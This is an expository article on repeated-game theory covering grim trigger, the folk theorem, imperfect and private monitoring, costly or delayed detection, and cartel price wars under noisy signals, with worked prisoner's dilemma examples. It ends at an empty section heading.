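# Repeated games when deviations are hidden or the other player's patience is unknown

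## How the threat of punishment sustains cooperation

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round. Economists use repeated games as their basic model of long-run relationships. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) lists applications that include collusion among firms, informal insurance and the evolution of reciprocal altruism. Because players can react to what happened in earlier rounds, someone who cheats a partner today may lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow. The prospect of that loss can keep people honest without a court or a contract. However, players can't punish cheating that they don't notice, and the threat does little to deter someone who cares little about the future.

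### The game and its two constants

In a repeated game, the players play a one-round game, called the stage game, over and over. The stage game is usually the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) uses the following version. The entries are one player's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles swapped.

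| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

In each round, a player earns 3 if the rival cooperates, plus 1 if the player defects. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). The rival's cooperation is worth 3 to the player, whether the player cooperates (3 instead of 0) or defects (4 instead of 1). In some other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting is larger against a cooperator than against a defector, but the constant gain here keeps the arithmetic short.

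If the players meet only once, both defect and get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a common view that the game shows a conflict between individual and group rationality, in which people who each pursue their own interest can all end up worse off than people who do not.

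### What the future is worth

Repetition helps sustain cooperation only to the extent that players value later payoffs. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 3 is worth 3δ now if it comes next round, 3δ² if it comes the round after, and so on.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod gave two reasons why the future counts for less than the present. People tend to value a payoff less the longer they must wait for it, and the players may never meet again because one of them moves away, changes jobs, dies or goes bankrupt. So δ can reflect impatience, the probability that the game continues for another round, or both. When it reflects both, δ is the discount for waiting multiplied by the probability of continuing. A player who values next year's income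 at 90% of this year's, and who sees a 90% chance that the relationship lasts until then, has a δ of 0.81.

On the second reading, the game is certain to end, but nobody knows when, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Experimenters reproduce this in the laboratory by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces this method to Roth and Murnighan's 1978 work.

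The uncertainty about the end is essential. Suppose both players know that round 100 is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect there. Then nothing in round 99 can affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) points out that when the end is fixed and known, the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round.

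### Grim trigger and the threshold of one third

In a repeated game, a strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history of play. The simplest strategy that punishes is grim trigger. A player who follows it cooperates until noticing a defection, and then defects forever.

Suppose both players follow grim trigger, and one of them considers a deviation, meaning any departure from the assigned strategy. If that player sticks to the plan, both cooperate for ever and the player gets 3 in every round. Since 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), this stream is worth

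3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If the player defects now, this round brings 4. The rival then defects for ever, and the best reply to a rival who always defects is to defect too, which brings 1 in every later round. The total is

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 4δ + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. A player who plans to wait a few rounds before defecting faces the same comparison later, so checking the first round is enough.

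| δ | Cooperate for ever | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 13 |

The punishment must also be credible, because a threat that the punisher would not want to carry out does not deter a player who thinks it through. The threat in grim trigger is credible because mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so once both players expect defection forever, neither can gain by cooperating. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that the strategies are mutual best replies after every history, including those the players never expected to reach.

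One third is a lenient requirement. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, a game with an expected length of one and a half rounds meets it. The punishment doesn't have to be permanent either. Maor and Solan note that tit-for-tat, under which a player copies the rival's previous move, also deters deviations when δ is at least 1/3. A single defection gains 1 now but loses the rival's cooperation, worth 3, in the next round, so a player has nothing to gain from it when 3δ ≥ 1. Other short punishments require more patience. If both players defect for just one round after a deviation and then return to cooperation, the deviator loses only 2 (getting 1 instead of 3), and δ must be at least 1/2.

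For other games, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, restate the general condition: grim trigger works when every player's δ is at least

(best possible payoff − cooperative payoff) / (best possible payoff − punishment payoff).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is again (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. A bigger temptation raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it. The payoff of 0 to a lone cooperator does not affect it, because the formula is derived on the assumption that the rival will cooperate.

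However patient the players are, it remains an equilibrium for both to always defect. The patience threshold marks only where cooperation becomes possible, and Dal Bó and Fréchette stress that people in experiments often fail to cooperate even where they could do so in equilibrium.

### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that patient players can sustain. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, provided the version closest to grim trigger. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, by threatening to switch to that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates.

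Fudenberg and Maskin went further by allowing harsher punishments. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. No equilibrium can give a player less, since the player can always secure that much. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain every feasible combination of payoffs in which each gets more than their minmax payoff. These payoffs are averages per round, with later rounds discounted, so receiving 3 in every round counts as 3.

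In the running example the minmax payoff is 1, because a player whose rival defects gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The two versions of the theorem therefore cover the same outcomes, including lopsided ones. For example, the players could agree to cooperate for three rounds, let player A alone defect in the fourth, and repeat the cycle. When both are very patient, A averages about 3.25 per round and B about 2.25, which B accepts because the alternative is 1.

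In other games, the minmax payoff can be well below any Nash equilibrium payoff, and punishing may hurt the punishers too. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this with a punishment of limited length. After a deviation, the players minmax each other for a set number of rounds, then return to the agreed path. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, this mutual punishment may be impossible, so their construction rewards the punishers afterwards with slightly higher payoffs. That requires a game in which the players' payoffs can vary independently enough for one to gain without the others (the "full dimensionality" condition). In Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player counterexample, everyone always receives the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. Payoffs below 1/4 cannot be sustained there at any δ below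 1, although the minmax payoff is 0.

Some punishments also call for a mixed action, which is a random choice between actions with fixed probabilities. Someone who must guess which hand hides a coin always wins against an opponent known to use the left hand, but wins only half the time against one who picks a hand at random. Punishers who randomise can therefore lower the punished player's minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the theorem holds even if players observe only the resulting action and not the probabilities behind it.

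### What the argument takes for granted

Everything so far depends on assumptions about what the players see and know. In the running example there are five.

- The rival sees the defection. If not, the defector collects 4 in every round, which beats 3 in every round at any δ.
- The rival sees it at once. The calculation allows the defector just one round at 4 before the punishment starts. As Capitaine and colleagues observe, slower detection calls for more patience.
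- Everyone sees it. The move from cooperation to punishment works smoothly because all the players know that it has begun. If only some of them noticed the defection, the others would go on cooperating, and might take the punishment itself for cheating.
- The rival is patient too. A rival whose δ is 0.2 will defect in the first round whatever the player threatens, and a player who cooperates in that round gets 0.
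- The players' patience is common knowledge: each knows that the other is patient, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two patient players may otherwise both defect, each because of a suspicion that the other is impatient or expects defection.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call common knowledge of the exact discount factor "undoubtedly a strong assumption". With visible actions, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if it is common knowledge that both discount factors are at least 1/3, so the players don't need to know the exact values.

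### Hidden actions and unknown patience

The first three assumptions concern what players observe, and the last two concern what the players are like. Game theorists distinguish imperfect monitoring, which means not seeing what another player did, from incomplete information, which means not knowing a fixed fact about another player, such as their discount factor.

Secret price-cutting is a case of imperfect monitoring, and Kandori (2001) names it as an application in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*. Suppose two cement producers agree to keep prices high, and one quietly offers a large customer a discount. The other producer may understand its competitor's costs, motives and patience perfectly, but it cannot see the invoice. When its own sales fall, it cannot tell whether the competitor undercut it or the customer built less that month.

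Suppose each of two partners in a small workshop sees every hour the other works, but one may have a job offer in another city. No action is hidden, but the partner who would stay does not know the other's δ, which here is how likely the other thinks the business is to last. Because the job offer is a single fact, each day's conduct can reveal something about it. A firm that can cut its price in secret, however, makes a new hidden choice every month, so learning what it did in March does not show what it did in April. Both problems can occur together, as when a firm sees its sales fall without knowing what its competitor charged or whether that competitor is close to bankruptcy.

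Wolitzky defines three kinds of monitoring by the signals that players receive after each round. Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every action. Grim trigger and the folk theorem as stated above assume perfect monitoring.

Under public monitoring, all the players see the same signal, which may be noisy. Wolitzky gives an example from Green and Porter's 1984 work on cartels, in which firms each choose how much to produce and then observe the market price. A low price may mean that someone overproduced or that demand was weak. Capitaine and colleagues treat agreed mixed actions in a similar way. If a player has promised to cooperate with probability 0.9 and then defects, the others see the defection, but it may be an honest result of the promised randomisation. In both cases the players share a history, so they can agree in advance which signals will start a punishment.

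Players have no shared history under private monitoring, because each receives a separate signal. In Wolitzky's example, taken from Stigler's 1964 work, each firm sets its own price and then sees only its own sales. A firm with poor sales does not know whether the others had poor sales too, or whether they suspect anyone of cheating. If it starts a price war, the others may not know why.

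## Deviations that leave no trace or are seen late

Suppose the two players in the running example never learn anything about each other's moves, so a defection leaves no trace. Renault and Tomala (2011), in *General properties of long-run supergames*, find that cooperation is then impossible. With the same payoffs as in our example, each player averages 1 in every equilibrium, however patient both are.

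Suppose a strategy tells both players to cooperate in some round. A player who cooperates gets 3 now and later payoffs worth X from the next round on. A player who defects gets 4 now. The rival's later moves can depend only on what the rival has seen, which is the same in both cases. If the defector then carries on as though nothing had happened, the later payoffs are again worth X. Defecting therefore gives 4 + δX and cooperating gives 3 + δX, so defecting is better at every δ, however patient the player is.

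The same reasoning applies when signals are noisy. A deviation is then undetectable if it doesn't change the probabilities of the other players' signals. Such a deviation doesn't change their later behaviour on average either.

All this assumes that players can't infer the rival's action from their own payoff. In the running example they could, since a cooperator who receives 0 instead of 3 knows that the rival defected. The rest of this section therefore assumes that players don't see their payoffs as they accumulate, as when two partners settle their accounts only when the business closes. Ehud Lehrer, in *Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions and Observable Payoffs* (1992), studied the opposite case, in which each player learns their own payoff after every round. With the payoffs used here, that would amount to perfect monitoring.

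### When the deviator would lose information

The argument above also assumes that the defector can carry on as though nothing had happened, which is not always possible. In another example by Renault and Tomala with the same payoffs, player A sees nothing, while player B sees A's move only in rounds when B cooperates. A therefore cannot detect B's defections, but B does not find out what A did in the rounds when B defects.

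A mediator, a neutral third party, can use this to deter B. In each round the mediator privately tells each player what to do, and afterwards asks B what A did. Usually the mediator tells both to cooperate, but now and then tells A to defect. If B's report ever differs from A's instructions, the mediator tells both to defect for ever. After defecting, B has to guess what A did, and will sooner or later guess wrong. Renault and Tomala make the surprise defections rarer as the game goes on, so that both players' long-run averages tend to 3.

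With discounting, a constant rate of surprises also works. Suppose A defects in one round in ten, so that B averages 2.7 by cooperating. If B defects once and reports that A cooperated, B gains 1 now but faces a 10% chance that its average drops from 2.7 to 1 for all later rounds. B is better off cooperating when 1 − δ ≤ 0.1 × 1.7 × δ, or when δ is at least about 0.85.

Without the mediator, cooperation fails again. B's moves cannot affect A's later moves, so B defects in every round, and A's best reply is also to defect.

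A profitable deviation is impossible to deter when it gives the other players the same signals as the assigned action would have, and gives the deviator at least as much information. Renault and Tomala (2004), in *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, credit these two conditions to Lehrer. Under the second condition, if the assigned action would have let the player tell two of the rival's moves apart, the deviation does too. The deviator can then work out what they would have seen and answer any question about it.

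Both conditions appear in Lehrer's results for two players. *Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions* (1992) studies players who may receive private hints from a common source before they act. According to Renault and Tomala's survey, when signals contain no noise and each player can learn something from them, the sustainable payoffs are those that leave no profitable deviation of this kind and give each player at least the minmax payoff. These payoffs are undiscounted, so players care only about their long-run average, which neither a single gain nor any finite time spent on testing changes. The result therefore shows what is possible in the limit, but not whether players with a δ of 0.9 are patient enough.

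### Actions that look alike from outside

Many actions are only partly visible. A customer can see whether a supplier delivered, but perhaps not whether the supplier used cheaper material. Lehrer modelled this by sorting each player's actions into classes. After every round, all players learn the class of each player's action, but not which action in that class the player chose. In this model, what players learn about others doesn't depend on their own actions, so they never lose information by deviating.

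*Finitely repeated games with semi-standard monitoring* (Contou-Carrère and Tomala, 2010) restates Lehrer's result for this case. Call a combination of actions safe if no player can gain by switching alone to another action that looks the same to the other players. The sustainable payoffs are the averages of payoffs from safe combinations, as long as each player gets at least their minmax payoff. If no two actions of any player look alike, all combinations are safe and the result is the ordinary folk theorem. If all of each player's actions look alike, the only safe combinations are the Nash equilibria of the stage game.

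Adding a third action to the running example illustrates the intermediate case. Besides cooperating or defecting, a player can now skimp, which saves some effort and looks exactly like cooperating.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival skimps | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Player skimps | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Player defects | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A player gets half a point more by skimping than by cooperating, whatever the rival does, and nobody can see the difference, so no equilibrium at any δ can include honest cooperation. The players can still deter open defection. If both skimp, each gets 2.5. A player who defects gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, so grim trigger sustains mutual skimping when δ is at least (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 1) = 1/4. When skimping is invisible, players get at most 2.5 each, even at a δ of 0.99, whereas with perfect monitoring they could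 get 3 each at any δ of at least 1/3.

Contou-Carrère and Tomala extend the limit to discounted games. At every discount factor δ, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players do not randomise uses only safe combinations, both in normal play and during punishments.

Requiring punishments to be credible can rule out further outcomes. In one example, player 1 has an action that would hold player 2 to a payoff of 2, but another action in the same class pays player 1 more whatever player 2 does, so player 1 would secretly use that one instead. The harshest punishment that player 1 would carry out leaves player 2 with 4. Player 2 will therefore not accept an outcome that gives both players 3, although Lehrer's condition allows it because that condition does not require threats to be credible.

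### Detection that may fail

Now suppose that a defection is sometimes detected. For example, two partners might share an accountant who checks a random tenth of their transactions and reports any cheating to both. Let the detection probability q be the chance that both players learn of a defection in the round it happens. There are no false alarms, so an honest player never triggers a punishment.

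Both players follow grim trigger. A player who always cooperates gets 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects once gets 4 now. With probability q, the partners then defect for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) from the next round on. With probability 1 − q, nobody notices and cooperation continues, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ × [q + 3(1 − q)] / (1 − δ).

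Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − δ − 2qδ, or

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q).

The 2 is what the defector loses in each round of punishment. A player who plans to keep defecting until someone notices faces the same threshold, because each unnoticed defection leaves the players in the same position as before. The last column of the table gives the expected length of the game if δ is the probability that it continues after each round.

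| Detection probability q | Lowest δ for cooperation | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 51 |

People who deal with each other every week and expect to go on for a year can just about sustain cooperation even if the chance of detecting a deviation is only 1% (q = 0.01). If there is no chance of detection (q = 0), they can't sustain it however long they expect the relationship to last.

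A harsher punishment could make up for a lower q, because deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows. Halving q and doubling the loss leaves the threshold unchanged. In the running example, the punishment can't be made harsher, because grim trigger already holds the defector to the minmax payoff of 1.

### Detection that comes late

Detection can also be certain but slow. Suppose the players see each defection k rounds late, so that k = 0 is the ordinary case of perfect monitoring. After a first defection, the punishment is on its way whatever the defector does next, so there is no reason to stop. The defector collects 4 in each of k + 1 rounds and 1 in every round after that. The total is

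[4(1 − δ^(k+1)) + δ^(k+1)] / (1 − δ).

This is no more than 3/(1 − δ) when 4 − 3δ^(k+1) ≤ 3, which gives

δ ≥ (1/3)^(1/(k+1)).

For a delay of 4 rounds the threshold is about 0.80, and for 11 rounds about 0.91. If the rounds are months, a delay of 11 rounds means the punishment starts a year after the first defection. A monthly δ of 0.91 gives a payoff a year away a weight of about one third, so the requirement is the same as before, applied to a year instead of a month.

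Detection at random moments deters better than a fixed delay of the same average length. A persistent defector collects 4 for ten rounds on average at q = 0.1, and for exactly ten rounds with a fixed delay of 9 rounds. The threshold discount factor is 0.83 with random detection and 0.90 with the fixed delay. In both cases, cooperation requires that a payoff of 1 in the round when the punishment begins be worth at least 1/3 today, on average. Because of discounting, very early detection raises this average by more than very late detection lowers it.

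Fixed delays do not change what very patient players can achieve. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to games in which every player eventually sees every action, even if delays differ between pairs of players. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extend it to random delays, including cases where some information never arrives. With random delays, one player may know of a defection while another does not, so the players in their equilibria wait to react until the information has very probably reached everyone.

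### Paying to look

So far, players have received information for free, but they often have to gather it themselves, for example by visiting a partner's warehouse or collecting a competitor's prices. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) consider players who can pay to see exactly what a rival did but can't tell whether the rival paid to watch them.

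Grim trigger fails in this setting, however little payoff a player gives up to look. Both players are certain to cooperate in the first round, so a player would learn nothing by looking, and neither player looks. A first-round defection therefore goes unseen, and each player prefers to defect unless the signals they get without looking are good enough to act on.

Having players defect occasionally gives their rivals something to see, but Miyagawa and colleagues point out that this isn't enough to make the rivals look. Players pay to look only if what they see could change what they should do next. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma is willing to defect after every possible history, defecting is always among the player's best choices, so the player has no use for information about the rival.

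Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, solve the problem by quizzing the players. In their example, two partners can each work or shirk. Each gets 1 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one works, the worker gets −1 and the shirker gets 2. Looking at the other partner's action costs C.

The partners divide time into segments of K rounds. In each segment, each partner secretly picks one random round in which to look and two random rounds in which to do the opposite of the plan. At the end of the segment, both simultaneously announce when they looked, what they saw and when they departed from the plan. If the announcements contradict each other, both shirk for ever. A partner who didn't look but claims to have seen the other following the plan in some round is wrong with probability 2/K. A partner who shirks more often than the rules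 allow has at least a 1/K chance of being seen.

The planned departures serve the same purpose as the surprise defections in Renault and Tomala's example, and Ben-Porath and Kahneman trace the idea to Lehrer. Similarly, a shop owner who suspects that the night guard sleeps on duty could leave a different door unlocked each week and ask in the morning which one it was. The guard then has a reason to make the rounds even if no burglar ever comes, because the owner will ask about the door.

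The partners must also be willing to choose at random when to look. Because of discounting, looking early in a segment lowers a partner's payoff slightly more than looking late, so a partner would otherwise put it off. Ben-Porath and Kahneman adjust the payoffs in the next segment to offset these losses exactly. The need for this compensation is also why they don't have each player look with a small probability in every round. A player might by chance have to look many times in a row, and the compensation due could then exceed what the game's payoffs allow.

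Since each partner looks only once per segment, the cost per round is C/K, which is small if K is large. Ben-Porath and Kahneman prove that sufficiently patient players can therefore come as close as they like to any payoffs that the folk theorem allows, however much a look costs. This takes a great deal of patience. Suppose a look costs 8, which is eight times what a partner gains per round from cooperation, and the partners aim for 0.9 each. Segments must then be longer than 200 rounds. A δ of about 0.99998 is enough by the bound in the proof, which corresponds to an expected 54,000 rounds. The bound is crude and less patience may be enough, but rare checks give a low detection probability, so the scheme needs patient players for the same reason as before.

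In this scheme the players talk to each other, which antitrust law often forbids competing firms to do. Miyagawa and colleagues show that talking is unnecessary. In their equilibrium, players mostly cooperate but defect with a small probability. From time to time, a public random event, such as the last digit of a stock index, is the signal for everyone to look. Another random draw may then pick a player to be tested. That player must answer with an ordinary move in the game, choosing one action if a certain other player cooperated in the previous round and a different action if not, and has to guess if they didn't look in order to save the cost.

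The examination brings back the original problem, because everyone who looked already knows the right answer and so has no reason to incur the cost of watching the examinee give it. Miyagawa and colleagues avoid this problem by using free but noisy signals. One player acts as referee, judges the answer from such a signal and reports the verdict through a move in a later round, which the others have a reason to watch. An examinee who fails gets slightly lower payoffs in the next stretch of cooperation. This works only if each player's actions have some effect on someone else's free signals. In Ben-Porath and Kahneman's model, players don't need free signals because they can announce what they saw.

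## Public signals that are sometimes wrong

The accountant who checked a tenth of the partners' transactions never accused an honest partner. Most evidence of cheating is less reliable. A cement producer that punishes its competitor for every fall in sales will sometimes punish a competitor that kept its word.

### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated collusion among firms as a problem of information. Each member of a cartel gains by secretly breaking the agreement, so the cartel has to find out who is giving discounts. Discounts to many customers are hard to hide. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each discount, it has a 63% chance of learning about at least one of 100 discounts, and a chance above 99.99% for 1,000. Stigler concluded that collusion works better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. It should work best against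 governments that open sealed bids in public, because every firm then learns every price.

Firms cannot rely on private buyers to report a rival's discounts, since buyers may invent an offer to get a better price. Firms therefore mostly have to infer discounts from customers who change suppliers, though some customers switch even without a discount. In Stigler's model, a firm suspects a rival when the firm loses unusually many old customers and the rival gains unusually many of them. With the limits Stigler chose for what counts as unusual, this happens by chance about 10% of the time. A price-cutter who stays within the limits can still gain. With five sellers, and customers who return to their usual seller 90% of the time, it can win customers worth 14.6% of average sales from each rival if there are 20 buyers, but only 2.6% if there are 400, because chance movements largely cancel out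 in a larger group. Firms could set stricter limits, but they would then suspect innocent rivals more often.

### Price wars without cheating

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) showed how a cartel can operate when firms see only the market price, which reflects both their total output and random changes in demand. The firms agree to restrict output and set a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the ordinary competitive level for a fixed time, then restrict it again.

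A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The firms set the agreed output, the trigger price and the length of the war so that the added risk exactly offsets the extra profit from producing slightly more, which leaves no firm with a reason to cheat. Even though no firm cheats, weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger and starts a war. In one of Green and Porter's illustrations, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in each week of normal trading, and a war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore spend about a fifth of their time at war.

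When the price falls, each firm can infer that the others kept to the agreement and that weak demand was the cause. They must still start a price war, because if they forgave low prices whenever no one had cheated, they would always forgive them, and overproducing would carry no risk. Once the price war begins, each firm does best by producing its competitive output, because its rivals are producing theirs.

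Green and Porter showed that recurrent price wars can be part of a stable cartel, and Porter tested the idea on records of an American railway cartel of the 1880s. Economists had often taken a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel had collapsed, and some had argued that governments need not intervene in such markets. Green and Porter also note that a cartel may do best to produce more than a monopolist would. The firms give up some profit in normal times, but each then has less to gain by cheating, so price wars can be fewer or shorter.

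### What false alarms cost

The same trade-off appears in the running example, where the two players are partners who can't see each other's work but both learn after each round whether a customer complained. A complaint has probability 0.1 if both partners cooperated and 0.2 if one defected.

The payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 are now averages over good and bad luck. A partner's actual earnings in a round depend only on that partner's own action and on whether there was a complaint, so they contain no extra information about the rival. For example, a cooperator might earn 6 in a round without a complaint and lose 24 in a round with one, which averages 3 if the rival cooperates and 0 if the rival defects.

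The following calculation adapts an example by Wolitzky. Let a be the probability of a complaint when both partners cooperate, and b the probability when one defects. The partners cooperate until a complaint arrives. A public random draw then decides whether they forgive it or defect for ever. Let r be the probability that they defect for ever, and let V be each partner's average payoff per round, with the risk of a breakdown included. A breakdown reduces the average from V to 1 in all later rounds. In today's terms, a complaint therefore costs each partner an expected

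K = rδ(V − 1) / (1 − δ).

Defecting brings 1 more today and raises the probability of a complaint by b − a. It does not pay if (b − a)K ≥ 1, so a complaint must cost at least 1/(b − a). Complaints also arrive when both partners cooperate, and these false alarms cost each partner aK per round on average. The partners therefore do best to keep K as small as deterrence allows, which gives

V = 3 − a/(b − a).

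In the example, a complaint must reduce each partner's payoff by 10 to deter defection, because defecting gains 1 and raises the probability of a complaint by only 0.1. One honest round in ten also ends with a complaint, so deterrence lowers each partner's payoff by 1 per round on average, and V is 2 instead of 3.

The partners must also be patient enough for a breakdown to cost this much. Even if every complaint ends cooperation (r = 1), K reaches 1/(b − a) only when

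δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2b − 3a).

Without false alarms (a = 0), this is the earlier condition for a detection probability of b.

| Complaint if both cooperate (a) | Complaint after one defection (b) | Best symmetric payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 10/17 ≈ 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1 (no cooperation) | none |

In a symmetric equilibrium, both partners take the same action after every history. The payoff depends only on how many times more likely a complaint is after a defection. If a complaint is at most one and a half times as likely, deterring defection would cancel the entire gain from cooperation, so no symmetric equilibrium can sustain cooperation.

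Greater patience does not raise V, because δ does not appear in the formula. Patient partners lose more from each breakdown, but this also lets them forgive more complaints, and the two effects cancel exactly. The next table shows this for a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Its last column gives the payoff from strict grim trigger, under which every complaint ends cooperation.

| δ | Chance that a complaint ends cooperation | Average rounds of cooperation | Payoff | Payoff under strict grim trigger |
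|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/11 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 19 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 99 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 999 | 2 | 1.02 |

Under strict grim trigger, more patient partners do worse. Cooperation lasts ten rounds on average whatever δ is, and more patient partners put more weight on the rounds after it ends.

Temporary price wars do no better. Very patient partners could defect for about ten rounds after each complaint and then return to cooperating. Cooperation would last ten rounds on average before the next complaint, so their average payoff would again be 2, midway between the 3 from mutual cooperation and the 1 from mutual defection.

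### Today's payoff and tomorrow's promises

The partners could try many other rules, such as forgiving the first complaint and punishing the second, or fighting longer each time. Checking such rules one by one would never end. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found a way to deal with all of them at once, which Wolitzky sets out in detail. They split a player's average payoff v into two parts:

v = (1 − δ) × today's payoff + δ × expected promised payoff.

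The promised payoff is the average payoff from the next round on, and it depends on today's signal. Together with today's payoff, the promises must add up to v, and they must leave no player with a reason to deviate today. Each promised payoff must also be an equilibrium payoff itself, because otherwise the players could not keep the promise.

That last condition leads to a useful test, though it looks circular. A set of payoffs is self-generating if the players can produce every payoff in it with promises of future payoffs from the same set. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. After each signal, the players look up the payoff promised for that signal and split it into a current payoff and new promises. The set must be bounded because otherwise the players could justify any payoff by promising ever larger payoffs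 and never delivering them.

At δ = 10/11, the payoffs 1 and 2 (for both partners alike) form a self-generating set in the complaint example. To produce 1, both defect today and promise 1 whatever happens. To produce 2, both cooperate today and promise 2 if there is no complaint and 1 if there is. A partner who cooperates then gets

(1/11) × 3 + (10/11) × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 2,

and a partner who defects gets

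(1/11) × 4 + (10/11) × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 2.

Defecting brings no gain, so 2 is an equilibrium payoff.

The same method shows that no symmetric equilibrium does better. Let V now be the highest symmetric payoff. The promise after a round without a complaint can be at most V. The promise after a complaint must be lower by at least (1 − δ)/(δ(b − a)) to deter defection. Since complaints arrive with probability a even when both players cooperate, the expected promise is below V by at least a times that amount. Substituting this into the equation for v gives V ≤ 3 − a/(b − a). The bound covers all symmetric rules, however complicated, because in each round a rule amounts to one promise for each signal.

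The method applies to strategies that depend only on the public signals. Players also remember their own past actions, so a player who randomises knows whether a complaint came after they defected or cooperated. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) shows that players can sometimes use the signals better by taking their own past actions into account, and so earn more than the best public strategies would give them.

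### A partnership that always wastes something

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, found a similar loss in a game where two partners each choose how much effort to put into a project that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. A success brings each partner 1, and effort costs each partner a fixed multiple of its square. The table shows the outcomes when this multiple is 2.8.

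| | Effort by each | Chance of success | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a single project | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Best equilibrium with repeated projects | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Best equal effort for both | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

At the best equal effort, one more unit of effort would lower a partner's payoff by 2 and raise it by only 1, because the other partner gets the rest of the benefit. To stop the partners from slacking, a failure would have to lower each partner's later payoffs by a further 1. Projects fail 29% of the time even when nobody slacks, so the punishments would take 0.29 per round from each partner on average, leaving each with only 0.07.

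In the best equilibrium, the partners avoid false alarms by working too hard. When each puts in 0.5, the project cannot fail unless someone slacks, so they can threaten to drop to the single-project effort forever after the first failure and never have to do it. However, the extra output is worth less than the extra effort it takes. Radner and colleagues proved that, at any δ below 1, the two partners' payoffs cannot average more than 0.30. Only partners who do not discount the future at all can reach the best outcome, because they lose nothing by watching the results for as long as they like before punishing anyone.

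The loss arises because both partners' efforts are hidden. If only a worker's effort is hidden and the employer's actions are visible, the employer can pay the worker more after a success and less after a failure. This gives the worker a reason to work, and whatever one side loses the other gains. Radner and colleagues point out that this fails when both efforts are hidden, because both partners must then gain after a success and lose after a failure. Their combined payoff therefore has to vary, and since it can't exceed the maximum, its average must be below the maximum.

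### Signals that show who deviated

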